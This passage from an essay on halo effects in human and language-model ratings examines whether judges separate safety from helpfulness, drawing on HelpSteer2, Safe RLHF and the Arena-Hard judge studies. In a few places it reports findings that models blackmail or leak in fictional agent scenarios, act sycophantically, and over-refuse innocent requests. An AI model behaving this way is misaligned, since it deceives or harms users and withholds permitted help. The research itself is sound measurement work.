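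| One salient trait | Gives too much weight to a striking feature, such as legible handwriting | Every score moves if the striking feature changes, but a change in any other trait moves only its own score |
| Failure to tell traits apart | Confuses what the criteria mean, perhaps from tiredness or a poor grasp of the guide | The scores for the confused traits move together, and the rest stay put |

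The causes should also produce different correlations. If one source fully explains the relationship between two ratings, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with that source. Suppose a rater's clarity and accuracy scores correlate at 0.80 and 0.70 with the same rater's overall verdict. If a general impression were the only link, clarity and accuracy would correlate at 0.56. If they correlate at 0.70 instead, something else connects them, such as confusion between the two criteria or true covariance. It is hard to distinguish a general impression from a salient trait that dominates it using correlations alone, so this requires an experiment that changes one trait at a time.

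In the interview experiment, the instructor's coldness lowered students' ratings of attributes that they could hardly have confused with it, so a failure to tell traits apart can't have been the main cause. The experiment doesn't show whether the students relied on an overall impression or on warmth alone, because Nisbett and Wilson changed both together.

Psychologists tested the three models against one another in the 1990s. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) describes an earlier study by Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, which found that the general-impression model explained halo better than the other two. The type of halo might still depend on the situation, so Lance, LaPointe and Stewart created rating conditions designed to bring out each of the three causes. Halo from a general impression appeared even in the conditions meant to produce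 the other two kinds. The researchers concluded that halo is a single phenomenon and proposed defining it as the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities.

That definition may be too narrow for scoring guides whose criteria overlap. A laboratory study can ask raters to judge clearly distinct qualities, but many guides for chatbot answers ask for both "helpfulness" and "completeness". Raters are much more likely to confuse criteria like these. A better-written guide could fix that confusion, but it would not stop raters from letting their general liking for an answer influence their scores.

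Raters also bring their own beliefs about which traits go together. In Cooper's 1981 account of halo, ratings drift towards those beliefs. A rater who believes that careful people are also honest will score the two traits alike, whatever the evidence. This should get worse with time, as the rater forgets details and relies more on those beliefs. In *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, which draws on Cooper's account, Tallarigo varied the delay between watching a performance and rating it, and found few strong effects. Forgetting may therefore matter less than expected, at least over the intervals in that experiment.

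### How much of a job rating is halo?

The largest body of evidence on the size of halo comes from job ratings, in which managers and colleagues rate workers on several dimensions. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) pooled 90 years of published correlations between such dimensions. They estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33% when the same supervisor gave both ratings and by 63% when the same colleague did.

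On those figures, a true correlation of 0.50 between two dimensions would appear as about 0.67 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.82 in a colleague's. Halo would account for a quarter of the correlation in the supervisor's ratings and nearly two fifths in the colleague's.

Most of the correlation between ratings of different parts of a job was real and not due to halo. After Viswesvaran and colleagues removed halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still explained 60% of the variance in job performance. Workers who do one part of a job well apparently tend to do the other parts well too.

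The 60% describes performance after these corrections, and the figure for raw ratings is much lower. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a contribution to a later debate about hiring tests, puts the general factor in the same meta-analysis at 27.4% when it is based on uncorrected correlations between different raters. It also cites a 2000 study by Scullen and colleagues in which differences between the people rated accounted for only 21% to 25% of the variance in ratings. Both sets of figures can be right, because the general factor in people's actual performance may be strong even if any single rating of it is noisy and depends partly on the rater.

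Some of the 60% may be rater error that the corrections missed rather than real performance. Comparing separate raters cannot remove the halo they share, which Eckes and Jin call "common rater halo". If everyone in an office overrates a charming colleague on every dimension, the shared error looks like good all-round performance.

### Can researchers isolate halo?

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the research on halo in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* and concluded that every major part of the standard view was wrong or doubtful. That view holds that halo is common, comes from the rater, inflates correlations and makes ratings worse. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because nobody could separate real correlations from illusory ones and the consequences of halo were often unclear.

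One of their objections is to the idea that an observed correlation is the true one plus an error. If that were so, a higher true correlation should raise the observed one by the same amount. Murphy and Reynolds had tested this in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), where people rated sets of videotapes whose true correlations between qualities varied widely. The true correlations had only a small effect on the ratings, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced a reliable difference in the scores. People overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small.

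Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found instead that the amount of halo error was unrelated to the true correlation between traits, as the general-impression model predicts. Part of the conflict may arise because a correlation cannot exceed 1, which leaves little room for exaggeration when traits are already closely related. In the paracetamol example without the refusal, harmlessness and capability correlate at 0.97 for a perfect judge, so halo could raise the correlation by at most 0.03. It is therefore best to look for halo in a set of answers where the traits are nearly independent.

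Halo also seems to depend heavily on what people are rating. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) measured the same raters' halo more than once as they rated people on tape. When the people on the tapes stayed the same but behaved differently, the stability coefficient averaged 0.20. When both the people and their behaviour changed, it was 0.18. Halo was moderately stable only when raters saw the same people doing the same things. So a rater who shows strong halo on one set of answers may show little on the next, and two raters, human or machine, can be compared fairly only on the same answers.

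Eckes and Jin quote Murphy, Jako and Anhalt as finding it "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings", but reply that a newer statistical model, by Jin and Chiu, can do so. The model relies on some criteria being harder than others. In a language exam, for example, most candidates might do better on completeness than on vocabulary. A normal rater's scores reflect those differences. The model classes a rater as subject to halo if their scores look as though every criterion were equally hard.

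Eckes and Jin applied this model to two sets of essays from a test of German for applicants to universities in Germany. In the set where 12 raters scored essays on nine criteria, it flagged three raters as possibly subject to halo. But it did not fit the data better than a standard model without halo in either set. It also relies on one symptom of halo, that a rater's marks show too little difference in difficulty between criteria. A rater who always marks vocabulary lower than completeness, but raises both marks for a likeable essay, could escape detection. The model is therefore useful for identifying raters who ignore the criteria, but it does not measure how much of each correlation is due to halo.

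Other solutions change who rates what. Eckes and Jin describe work by Lai and colleagues, who found signs of less halo when each rater scored only one trait than when each scored every trait. Single-trait scoring costs more because each essay needs several raters. It also can't remove common rater halo, since the raters scoring vocabulary and structure may both be swayed by the same elegant opening. Another option is to compare ordinary raters with experts, who are assumed to be mostly free of halo. But experts are expensive, and the assumption may be false.

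### Does halo always make ratings worse?

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt also questioned whether halo is as harmful as psychologists had assumed. Tallarigo reached a similar view from experimental data, in which measures of rater "error", including halo, did not always correspond to how inaccurate the ratings were. A simple calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose that harmlessness and capability truly correlate at 0.80 in a set of answers, and that a rater's reading of each trait contains as much random error as real variation. If the rater scores each trait only on its own evidence, the two scores correlate at 0.40 with each other and at 0.71 with their true values. A second rater also uses the evidence for each trait when scoring the other, and weights the two sources in the statistically best proportion. This rater's two scores correlate at 0.94, well above the true 0.80, so they show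 halo. But each score is also more accurate, correlating at 0.77 with its true value, because each trait carries information about the other.

That improvement is an average, and scores for unusual answers can get worse. Consider expert instructions for a crime, two standard deviations above average in capability and two below in harmlessness. Suppose both raters happen to read both traits without error but still allow for noise, as they do with every answer. The rater who keeps the evidence separate would score harmlessness one standard deviation below average. The other rater would score it only a third of a standard deviation below, because the expertise offsets most of the danger. Halo can therefore improve safety scores on ordinary answers while hiding the capable, harmful answers those scores are meant to catch.

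Whether halo matters thus depends on the purpose of the ratings. It may not matter to a company that ranks chatbots by average quality, but a company looking for dangerous answers among good ones needs discriminant validity, even if each separate score is noisier.

### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

The ratings that developers use to train chatbots raise the same questions on a larger scale. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored answers, most of them from chatbots, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people scored each answer, compared with one in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. After heavy filtering, HelpSteer2 contained 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

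| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

The agreement column gives weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.791.

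A correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is far higher than the correlations that alarmed Thorndike. Much of it probably comes from how the guidelines define the two traits. They describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and they include completeness in correctness as well as factual accuracy. An answer gets full marks for correctness only if it contains no errors, omits no necessary detail and finishes the task, and such an answer is almost bound to be helpful. The two scores differ in some of the guidelines' examples, but only slightly. For a yes-or-no question, the reply "No" earns 4 for both, while a correct full sentence earns 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

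However, the definitions cannot explain all of the correlation. Even if correctness and helpfulness were the same trait, independent random errors in the scores would keep their correlation below 1. The limit would be about 0.79 for single annotators' scores, the level at which annotators agree with one another, and about 0.92 for averages over three annotators, which are less noisy. The published correlation is higher than both limits, so the errors cannot all be independent. An annotator who overrates an answer's correctness tends to overrate its helpfulness too.

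This excess is small if the 0.943 was calculated from averages and large if it was calculated from single scores. Kappa is also only a rough approximation of reliability. Filtering out annotations that disagreed strongly probably raised the agreement figures, so the limits would be even lower without it. Shared errors can also arise without a general impression. For example, an annotator who overlooks a false date will naturally consider the answer both correct and helpful.

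Comparing scores across annotators would better test whether they distinguish correctness from helpfulness. If the two scores measure the same thing, one annotator's correctness score should agree with a second annotator's helpfulness score about as well as with that annotator's correctness score, at around 0.79. Much lower agreement would mean that annotators do distinguish the two traits, and that the halo effect in each annotator's scores had hidden this.

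The correlation between helpfulness and factual accuracy rose from 0.853 to 0.943 in the newer dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that nearly all of the newer answers were coherent, so factual accuracy decided how helpful they were. That is plausible, but the newer dataset also had more annotators per answer, which would reduce noise in the averages, and its scores for both attributes were more spread out. Either change would raise the correlation, even if people thought about the two attributes just as they had before.

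The correlation of 0.498 between coherence and helpfulness probably understates how closely the two are related. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation, and annotators agreed only moderately on them. Correcting for that disagreement raises the correlation to about 0.62 if it was calculated from averages of three annotators' scores, or 0.86 if from single scores.

The correlation of 0.060 for verbosity is a weak test of halo, and it doesn't prove that annotators can keep an attribute entirely separate. The verbosity scale runs from succinct to wordy, and neither end is better, so someone who likes an answer has no reason to rate it as more or less verbose. The low correlation does show that long answers did not get higher helpfulness scores, which is good for training. A favourable impression would instead raise scores for coherence and correctness, because those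 scales have a good end and a bad end.

If correctness and coherence were correlated only because both reflect a general impression, expressed as the helpfulness score, their correlation would be 0.47, the product of their correlations with helpfulness (0.943 × 0.498). Those two correlations cannot test this prediction, because they are compatible with any correlation between correctness and coherence from 0.18 to 0.76.

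HelpSteer2's annotators also marked every answer as safe or unsafe, but the published correlations omit this mark. An example in their guidelines suggests how safety could relate to quality. A user asks for ways to treat eczema, and the reply says that the user's body and soul may be "tainted" and recommends spiritual guidance. The reply fails on safety and gets 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness. Safety and quality are both low here because the advice is insulting as well as useless.

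Indirect evidence suggests that the quality scores carry information about safety. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model, built on Llama 3 70B, to predict human scores on the five attributes alone. They tested it on RewardBench, whose safety section checks whether a reward model scores a refusal higher than an answer that complies with an unsafe request. The model chose correctly in 92.8% of these cases, although its training data had no safety labels. The same base model reached only 81.2% when they trained it on data that Anthropic had collected partly to measure harmlessness.

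People who rate helpfulness may therefore be giving credit for appropriate refusals. This could be a halo effect or a reasonable view of what help means. However, the 92.8% comes from a weighted combination of five predicted scores, not helpfulness alone, and Wang and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best results on the benchmark.

### Safety and helpfulness on the same answers

Anthropic's data, published in 2022, contain more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They cover both helpfulness and harmfulness but cannot fill a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In some conversations, the company's workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and judged which was more harmful. They therefore judged each pair of answers on only one trait, so the two sets of judgments cannot be correlated.

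A researcher could partly work around the problem by averaging each model's helpfulness in the first set of conversations and its harmlessness in the second, then correlating the averages. This would show whether helpful models tend to be harmless, but it would not measure halo, because no rater scored both traits of one answer. A researcher could also train one scoring model on each set of comparisons and use both to score every answer, but the missing scores would then be predictions instead of human ratings. The helpfulness predictions for harmful conversations would be guesses, because the scoring model had no helpfulness labels for that kind of text. Wang and colleagues also point out that models often fail to exceed 70% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, even after training on them, and they suspect errors in the labels.

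In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) had workers first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. The workers then compared two answers to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, with instructions to treat the two independently. In one example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal that mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness, and a complete, well-organised reply wins on helpfulness.

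Dai and colleagues tested whether separate verdicts helped by also asking workers for a single overall preference on answers from the first round of their study. Workers agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the harmlessness comparisons, but on only 61.65% of the overall ones. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the workers' separate labels but less than 80% of their overall ones.

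Workers could agree on each trait because they shared a general impression of the answers, so their lower agreement on the combined verdict is more informative. If the safer answer had always been the more helpful one, workers would have had no trade-off to make, and an overall preference should have been at least as easy to agree on. The lower agreement suggests that the safer answer was often the less helpful one and that workers weighed the two traits differently. This is some evidence that people noticed a difference between safety and quality.

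The advantage of separate verdicts is modest, and it may not hold in other datasets. Two raters choosing at random would agree on half of these comparisons, so all three rates are closer to chance than to perfect agreement. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a related dataset collected with a similar procedure, reports agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. Those rates for separate verdicts are almost the same as the rate for the combined verdict in Safe RLHF. The comparison within Safe RLHF is fairer because it used the same answers, while the prompts and workers may have differed between the two projects. Still, the BeaverTails figures show that asking for two verdicts does not guarantee better agreement.

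The procedure also links the verdicts in ways that complicate a test for halo. In BeaverTails, workers saw each answer's safety label before they ranked anything. A worker who has just read that an answer is unsafe may find it less helpful too, which would be halo, or may try to ignore the label, or even overcorrect for it. Workers also had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness. That rule should have made agreement on harmlessness easier, since the label settles the order of any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, but agreement was slightly lower than for helpfulness.

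The prompts also affect how the traits are related. Harmlessness hardly varies in ordinary chatbot traffic, but Ji and colleagues used questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and workers labelled about 55% of the question-and-answer pairs unsafe. For a question about making methamphetamine, the guidelines count detailed instructions as both helpful and extremely harmful, so a worker who follows them will often rank the answers in opposite orders for helpfulness and safety. For the paracetamol question, a correct dose is both safe and helpful, so the two rankings will mostly match. The true correlation between safety and helpfulness can thus be negative for one set of prompts and positive for another, even when the same person applies the same definitions.

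Halo is easier to detect when the true correlation between two traits is negative, because halo shifts the correlation between their scores in the positive direction. With the individual workers' rankings, a researcher could check how often a worker's order for harmlessness matches the same worker's order for helpfulness, and how often it matches another worker's order for helpfulness. If matches are more frequent within workers than between them, the excess is halo specific to the individual worker. A worker who deliberately reverses the order to obey the guidelines would produce fewer matches within than between workers. This is the opposite error, but the usual measures of halo would count it as good discrimination between the traits.

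## Do a judge's scores on different criteria reduce to one factor?

Human raters' scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together, and language model judges' scores often do too. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, report an extreme case they call "factor collapse", in which four judges' scores on most criteria correlated above 0.93 with one another. Safety was one of the criteria, so the judges could be failing to tell safety apart from quality, but it could also be that better models get better scores on everything.

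### Five criteria in one response

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question. They asked the judge for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict, all in one response. They converted each verdict to a score from 1 to 5, on a scale that runs from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They instructed the judge not to mix the criteria and to call a tie when in doubt.

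The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all now several generations old. In the main comparison, they scored eleven models against an early version of GPT-4. These ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to another version of GPT-4. The rank correlation between two criteria, averaged over the four judges, exceeded 0.93 for most pairs. Scoring some of the criteria in separate requests changed the scores a lot but largely preserved the models' order.

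Factor analysis, which measures how closely each criterion's scores follow each factor (its loading), gave a similar result. With most judges, the criteria loaded heavily on other factors as well as their own (cross-loading), and to a similar degree from judge to judge. If the judges had kept the criteria apart, each criterion would have loaded mainly on its own factor.

Some judges scored safety less consistently than the other criteria, in that their safety scores ranked the models less alike from one question to the next. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this internal consistency, was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style with every judge, but lower for safety with some. GPT-3.5 Turbo also returned no usable safety verdict in 33.1% of comparisons, for example when it wrote "Safety: N/A", against 0.12% for correctness. The researchers recorded these failures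 as ties, so about a third of this judge's safety scores carry no information about the answers. "N/A" was often a reasonable reply, because the safety criterion applies only if a correct and complete answer would break a law or might harm someone, and most programming questions raise neither problem.

Alpha rises with the number of questions, so a value of 0.90 can come from weakly correlated scores. With 500 questions, an average correlation of only 0.018 between scores on any two questions is enough. Zhu, who comments on this study, accepts that using one benchmark for all four judges keeps differences between benchmarks out of the comparison. But errors that a judge repeats can raise alpha, so the judge with the highest value may not be the most accurate.

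Feuer, Tseng and colleagues combine alpha with two measures of how distinct the criteria are into one "psychometric validity" score. Alpha, the measure of consistency, counts for half of it, so a judge that consistently gave every criterion the same score would still get up to half of the maximum.

### How well the criteria predict the verdict

The researchers also measured how well a judge's five criterion scores predict its overall verdict, a property they call schematic adherence. They fitted the weighted sum of the criteria that best reproduced the verdicts, then a more flexible formula that added squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the better of the two formulas left unexplained.

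| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures seem inconsistent with correlations above 0.93. If one general impression determined all of a judge's scores for an answer, it should determine the overall verdict most of all. GPT-4o-mini roughly fits this pattern, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts were only weakly related to its own criterion scores.

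Some of the gap may come from the prompt, which instructs the judge to weight each criterion according to the task. A judge that follows this instruction might put correctness first for a proof and style first for a poem. A formula with the same weights for every question leaves that variation unexplained. But different weights change the verdict only when an answer's scores differ across criteria, since an answer that scores 4 on all five averages 4 under any weights.

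Missing verdicts probably contribute to the unexplained variation too. In the two comparisons without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave no usable score for 13% to 17% of the criteria. But missing verdicts can't explain all of it, because about 60% of QwQ-32B's variation was unexplained with both sets of models, even though its failure rate was 5.2% with one and 0.8% with the other.

Recording failures as ties can also inflate the correlations between criteria, because DeepSeek-R1-32B's failures seem to affect all five at once. Suppose two criteria are unrelated, and each has an average score one point below a tie and a standard deviation of one point. Replacing both scores with ties in 13.5% of cases would create a correlation of 0.12. At 40%, the failure rate in that judge's worst setting, the correlation would be 0.29.

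The two results are much less puzzling if they describe different levels. The appendix defines the regression over single judgments, each with its own five scores and verdict. Alpha treats the questions as items and compares whole models across them. The paper does not state whether the correlations above 0.93 compare single answers or the models' average scores, and these correlations can differ greatly.

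### Single answers and model averages

Suppose a judge scores answers on two criteria, and the scores on each have a variance of 1. For each criterion, 20% of the variance is between the answering models, because some models are better than others, and 80% is between answers by the same model. The models' underlying averages on the two criteria correlate at 0.95. Among answers by one model, the two scores correlate at only 0.10, so the judge separates the criteria well when it grades a particular answer.

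For single answers, the covariance is the sum of the two parts. Since each variance is 1, it is also the correlation:

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27

Averaging each model's scores over 500 questions leaves the differences between models intact but divides the variation within models by 500. The covariance and variance of the averages become:

covariance = 0.19 + 0.08 / 500 = 0.19016

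variance = 0.20 + 0.80 / 500 = 0.2016

correlation = 0.19016 / 0.2016 = 0.94

The same scores correlate at 0.27 or 0.94, depending on whether the researcher averages each model's scores across questions before calculating the correlation. The calculation assumes that both criteria divide their variance in the same way, that every model answers all 500 questions, and that a model's deviations from its average are independent across questions. Questions that are equally hard for every model would not change the correlation between averages, because they shift every model's average by the same amount.

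A judge with a severe halo effect would produce almost the same correlation between averages. The table shows the same calculation with stronger correlations within models.

| Correlation within models | Single answers | Averages over 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The averages therefore contain almost no information about whether a judge separates the criteria within an answer. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio has the same weakness when it is computed with questions as items, as in this study. It would be 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95 in all three rows.

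The example also shows how criteria can look interchangeable and still predict the verdict poorly. If the overall verdict correlated with a criterion at 0.95 between models and 0.30 within them, that criterion would leave 82% of the variation in single verdicts unexplained, but only 11% of the variation in the models' averages.

An earlier study with the same lead author suggests that the correlations above 0.93 do come from averages. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) used the same benchmark and the same five criteria, and reports a factor analysis of 12,000 individual judgments by GPT-4o. The published loadings imply roughly the following correlations.

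| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.85 | | | |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Conciseness | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.29 | |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Scores for correctness, completeness and style largely merge, even in single judgments. This could be a halo effect, where a judge's score on one criterion influences its scores on the others, or these qualities may actually vary together in the responses. Safety and conciseness scores don't merge with these three, and no two criteria have a correlation as high as 0.93.

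The same study's results look very different when scores are averaged for each model. For each of four judges, including GPT-4o, average style scores ranked the models in the same order as the overall verdict. Safety scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the verdict, and therefore with style. For single answers, GPT-4o's safety and style scores correlated at only 0.14. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the judges largely failed to separate safety from style.

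Averaging can also raise agreement between people and judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and judge ratings of how guarded chatbots' replies were. The ratings correlated at 0.60 across 300 single replies and at 0.78 when averaged for each of the 25 chatbots.

None of this rules out halo. The correlation of 0.95 between models in the worked example could be halo if one model's usual tone leads the judge to raise the scores of all its answers on every criterion. Eleven models is also a very small sample. If the correlation of 0.93 does compare their averages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.98.

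Feuer, Tseng and colleagues also converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. The unexplained variation fell from 26.2% to zero. They argue that Elo ratings hide real uncertainty, and the worked example suggests that plain averaging would hide much of it too. The perfect fit is also unsurprising because the flexible formula has 20 terms besides its constant, enough to fit any eleven models' ratings perfectly.

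### Are stronger models also safer?

When models' average scores on different criteria are highly correlated, the judge may be scoring the models correctly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used capability benchmarks. A judge that compares OPT-125M with GPT-4 should find GPT-4 more correct, more complete and better written.

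*AGC-Bench* (2026) measured the creativity of 83 models in six domains, using language model judges for some tests and fixed formulas for others. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance. A single factor also emerged from the formula-based tests alone, where judges can't have created it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then correlated that score with each safety benchmark, oriented so that a higher score meant safer behaviour.

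| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

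For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark was. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring it.

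The version of TruthfulQA they used has multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so a judge's halo effect cannot explain the benchmark's correlation with capability. A perfect judge's safety and capability scores should therefore rise together across models if "safety" means avoiding falsehoods, but they should move in opposite directions if it means resisting a user's pressure to agree.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a larger study found a similarly mixed pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. The main results held both for models from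 before October 2024 and for later ones.

Safety tests for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, also correlate with general knowledge in different directions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

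The same study shows that correlations across a small set of models can mislead. Among seven models, recognising that a harmless record was harmless had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues came close to checking a judge against an objective measure of safety when they applied five preference-training methods to a model. The judge's overall score on Arena-Hard Auto rose from 4.36 to between 10.6 and 15.7, while the average on safety benchmarks went from 47.9 to between 43.1 and 48.5. If the judge's safety scores had followed its overall score for these models, they would have shown a large safety gain that did not appear on the benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect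 because many of the benchmarks use harmful prompts, while Arena-Hard Auto contains mostly ordinary ones.

### Why ordinary questions reveal little about safety

Harmlessness scores can vary only if some answers are harmful. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues sorted Arena-Hard Auto's 250 topic categories into eleven groups, such as programming, mathematics, business and gaming. Cybersecurity is the only named group where dangerous requests seem likely to be common. The judge's average safety scores were nearly identical for most models.

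In the researchers' factor analysis, the three factors together accounted for only 4% of the variance in safety scores. They call this troubling and take it to mean that safety is almost entirely independent of the other criteria. That independence would be useful to anyone who wants separate scores, but the figure is little evidence of how judges score answers where safety is at stake.

Suppose that safety matters for only one question in twenty, and that the judge correctly calls a tie on safety for all the others. On the questions where it matters, the judge's safety and correctness scores correlate at 0.80, so it barely separates them. If the scores have the same average on both kinds of question, and correctness varies equally in both, the correlation over all questions is:

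0.80 × √0.05 = 0.18

This equals the correlation between safety and correctness implied by GPT-4o's loadings. The low figure is therefore equally compatible with a judge that confuses the two traits whenever safety matters and with one that separates them but adds random noise to its safety scores.

It does count against a halo effect that reaches every criterion, since a judge with that bias would have marked clumsy but harmless code as less safe. GPT-4o evidently seldom did, although its scores for correctness, completeness and style moved closely together. So its five scores did not reduce to one factor on ordinary questions, but this leaves open how it scores safety when an answer is both well written and dangerous.

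When labels vary little, measures of agreement between judges are also distorted. In one category of requests in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a judge's safety labels matched other judges' labels in 84.6% of cases, but kappa was only 0.02, so agreement was barely better than chance. Two judges that each labelled a random 92% of items safe would agree about as often.

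Safety can vary more across answers to harmful requests, but its correlation with helpfulness can then be negative, as with the BeaverTails question about methamphetamine. The sign also depends on the scoring guide. If half the answers to a harmful request are refusals and half comply fully, harmlessness and helpfulness have a correlation of −1 when the guide counts compliance as helpful, but a positive correlation when it treats refusal as the best answer.

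A similar trade-off appears across models, as those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more innocent ones that look harmful. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated how well models refused harmful requests on two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and how readily they answered the innocent ones. Across 134 models, the correlations between the two ranged from −0.67 to −0.77. Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative relation between these behaviours.

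Combining the two kinds of question can hide how safety and helpfulness relate within each kind. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.60 on medical questions, where bad advice is both unsafe and unhelpful, and at −0.60 on requests for help with crimes. If there are equal numbers of each kind, and each score has the same average and variance in both, the overall correlation is zero. A factor analysis of the combined scores would then suggest that safety and helpfulness are unrelated.

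### Factor analyses from 2026

Newer analyses of safety scores have not found a single factor that explains all the variation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined judge scores from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for probing models in simulated conversations. Petri's default scoring guide has 38 dimensions, of which 14 were active in this test. The largest component explained 52.7% of the variance in the scores, four components explained 80% and six explained 90%. If all 14 dimensions had equal variances and correlated equally, a largest component of 52.7% would mean a correlation of about 0.49 between any two dimensions.

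That is a strong common component, but much weaker than the correlations above 0.93 in the Arena-Hard study. The component may reflect the judge's impression of how badly a conversation went, or a real tendency for deception, manipulation and similar faults to occur together. Petri's guide is mainly about a model's conduct, so the analysis can't show how safety scores relate to scores for doing a task well.

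Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and also rejected a single factor. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, which suggests that honesty and harmlessness can vary independently across models. However, the truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests accuracy more than honesty, with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

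The three factors also line up with the ways in which the benchmarks score answers.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

Each factor could therefore partly reflect a trait and partly reflect the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to separate the two. Refusal strictness is the most convincing trait. A judge's general bias toward a model should raise that model's scores on all four judge-scored benchmarks, but scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering innocent requests, move in the opposite direction from the rest. Contextual harm is less convincing because its two benchmarks share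 a simple scoring rule and correlate at only 0.58.

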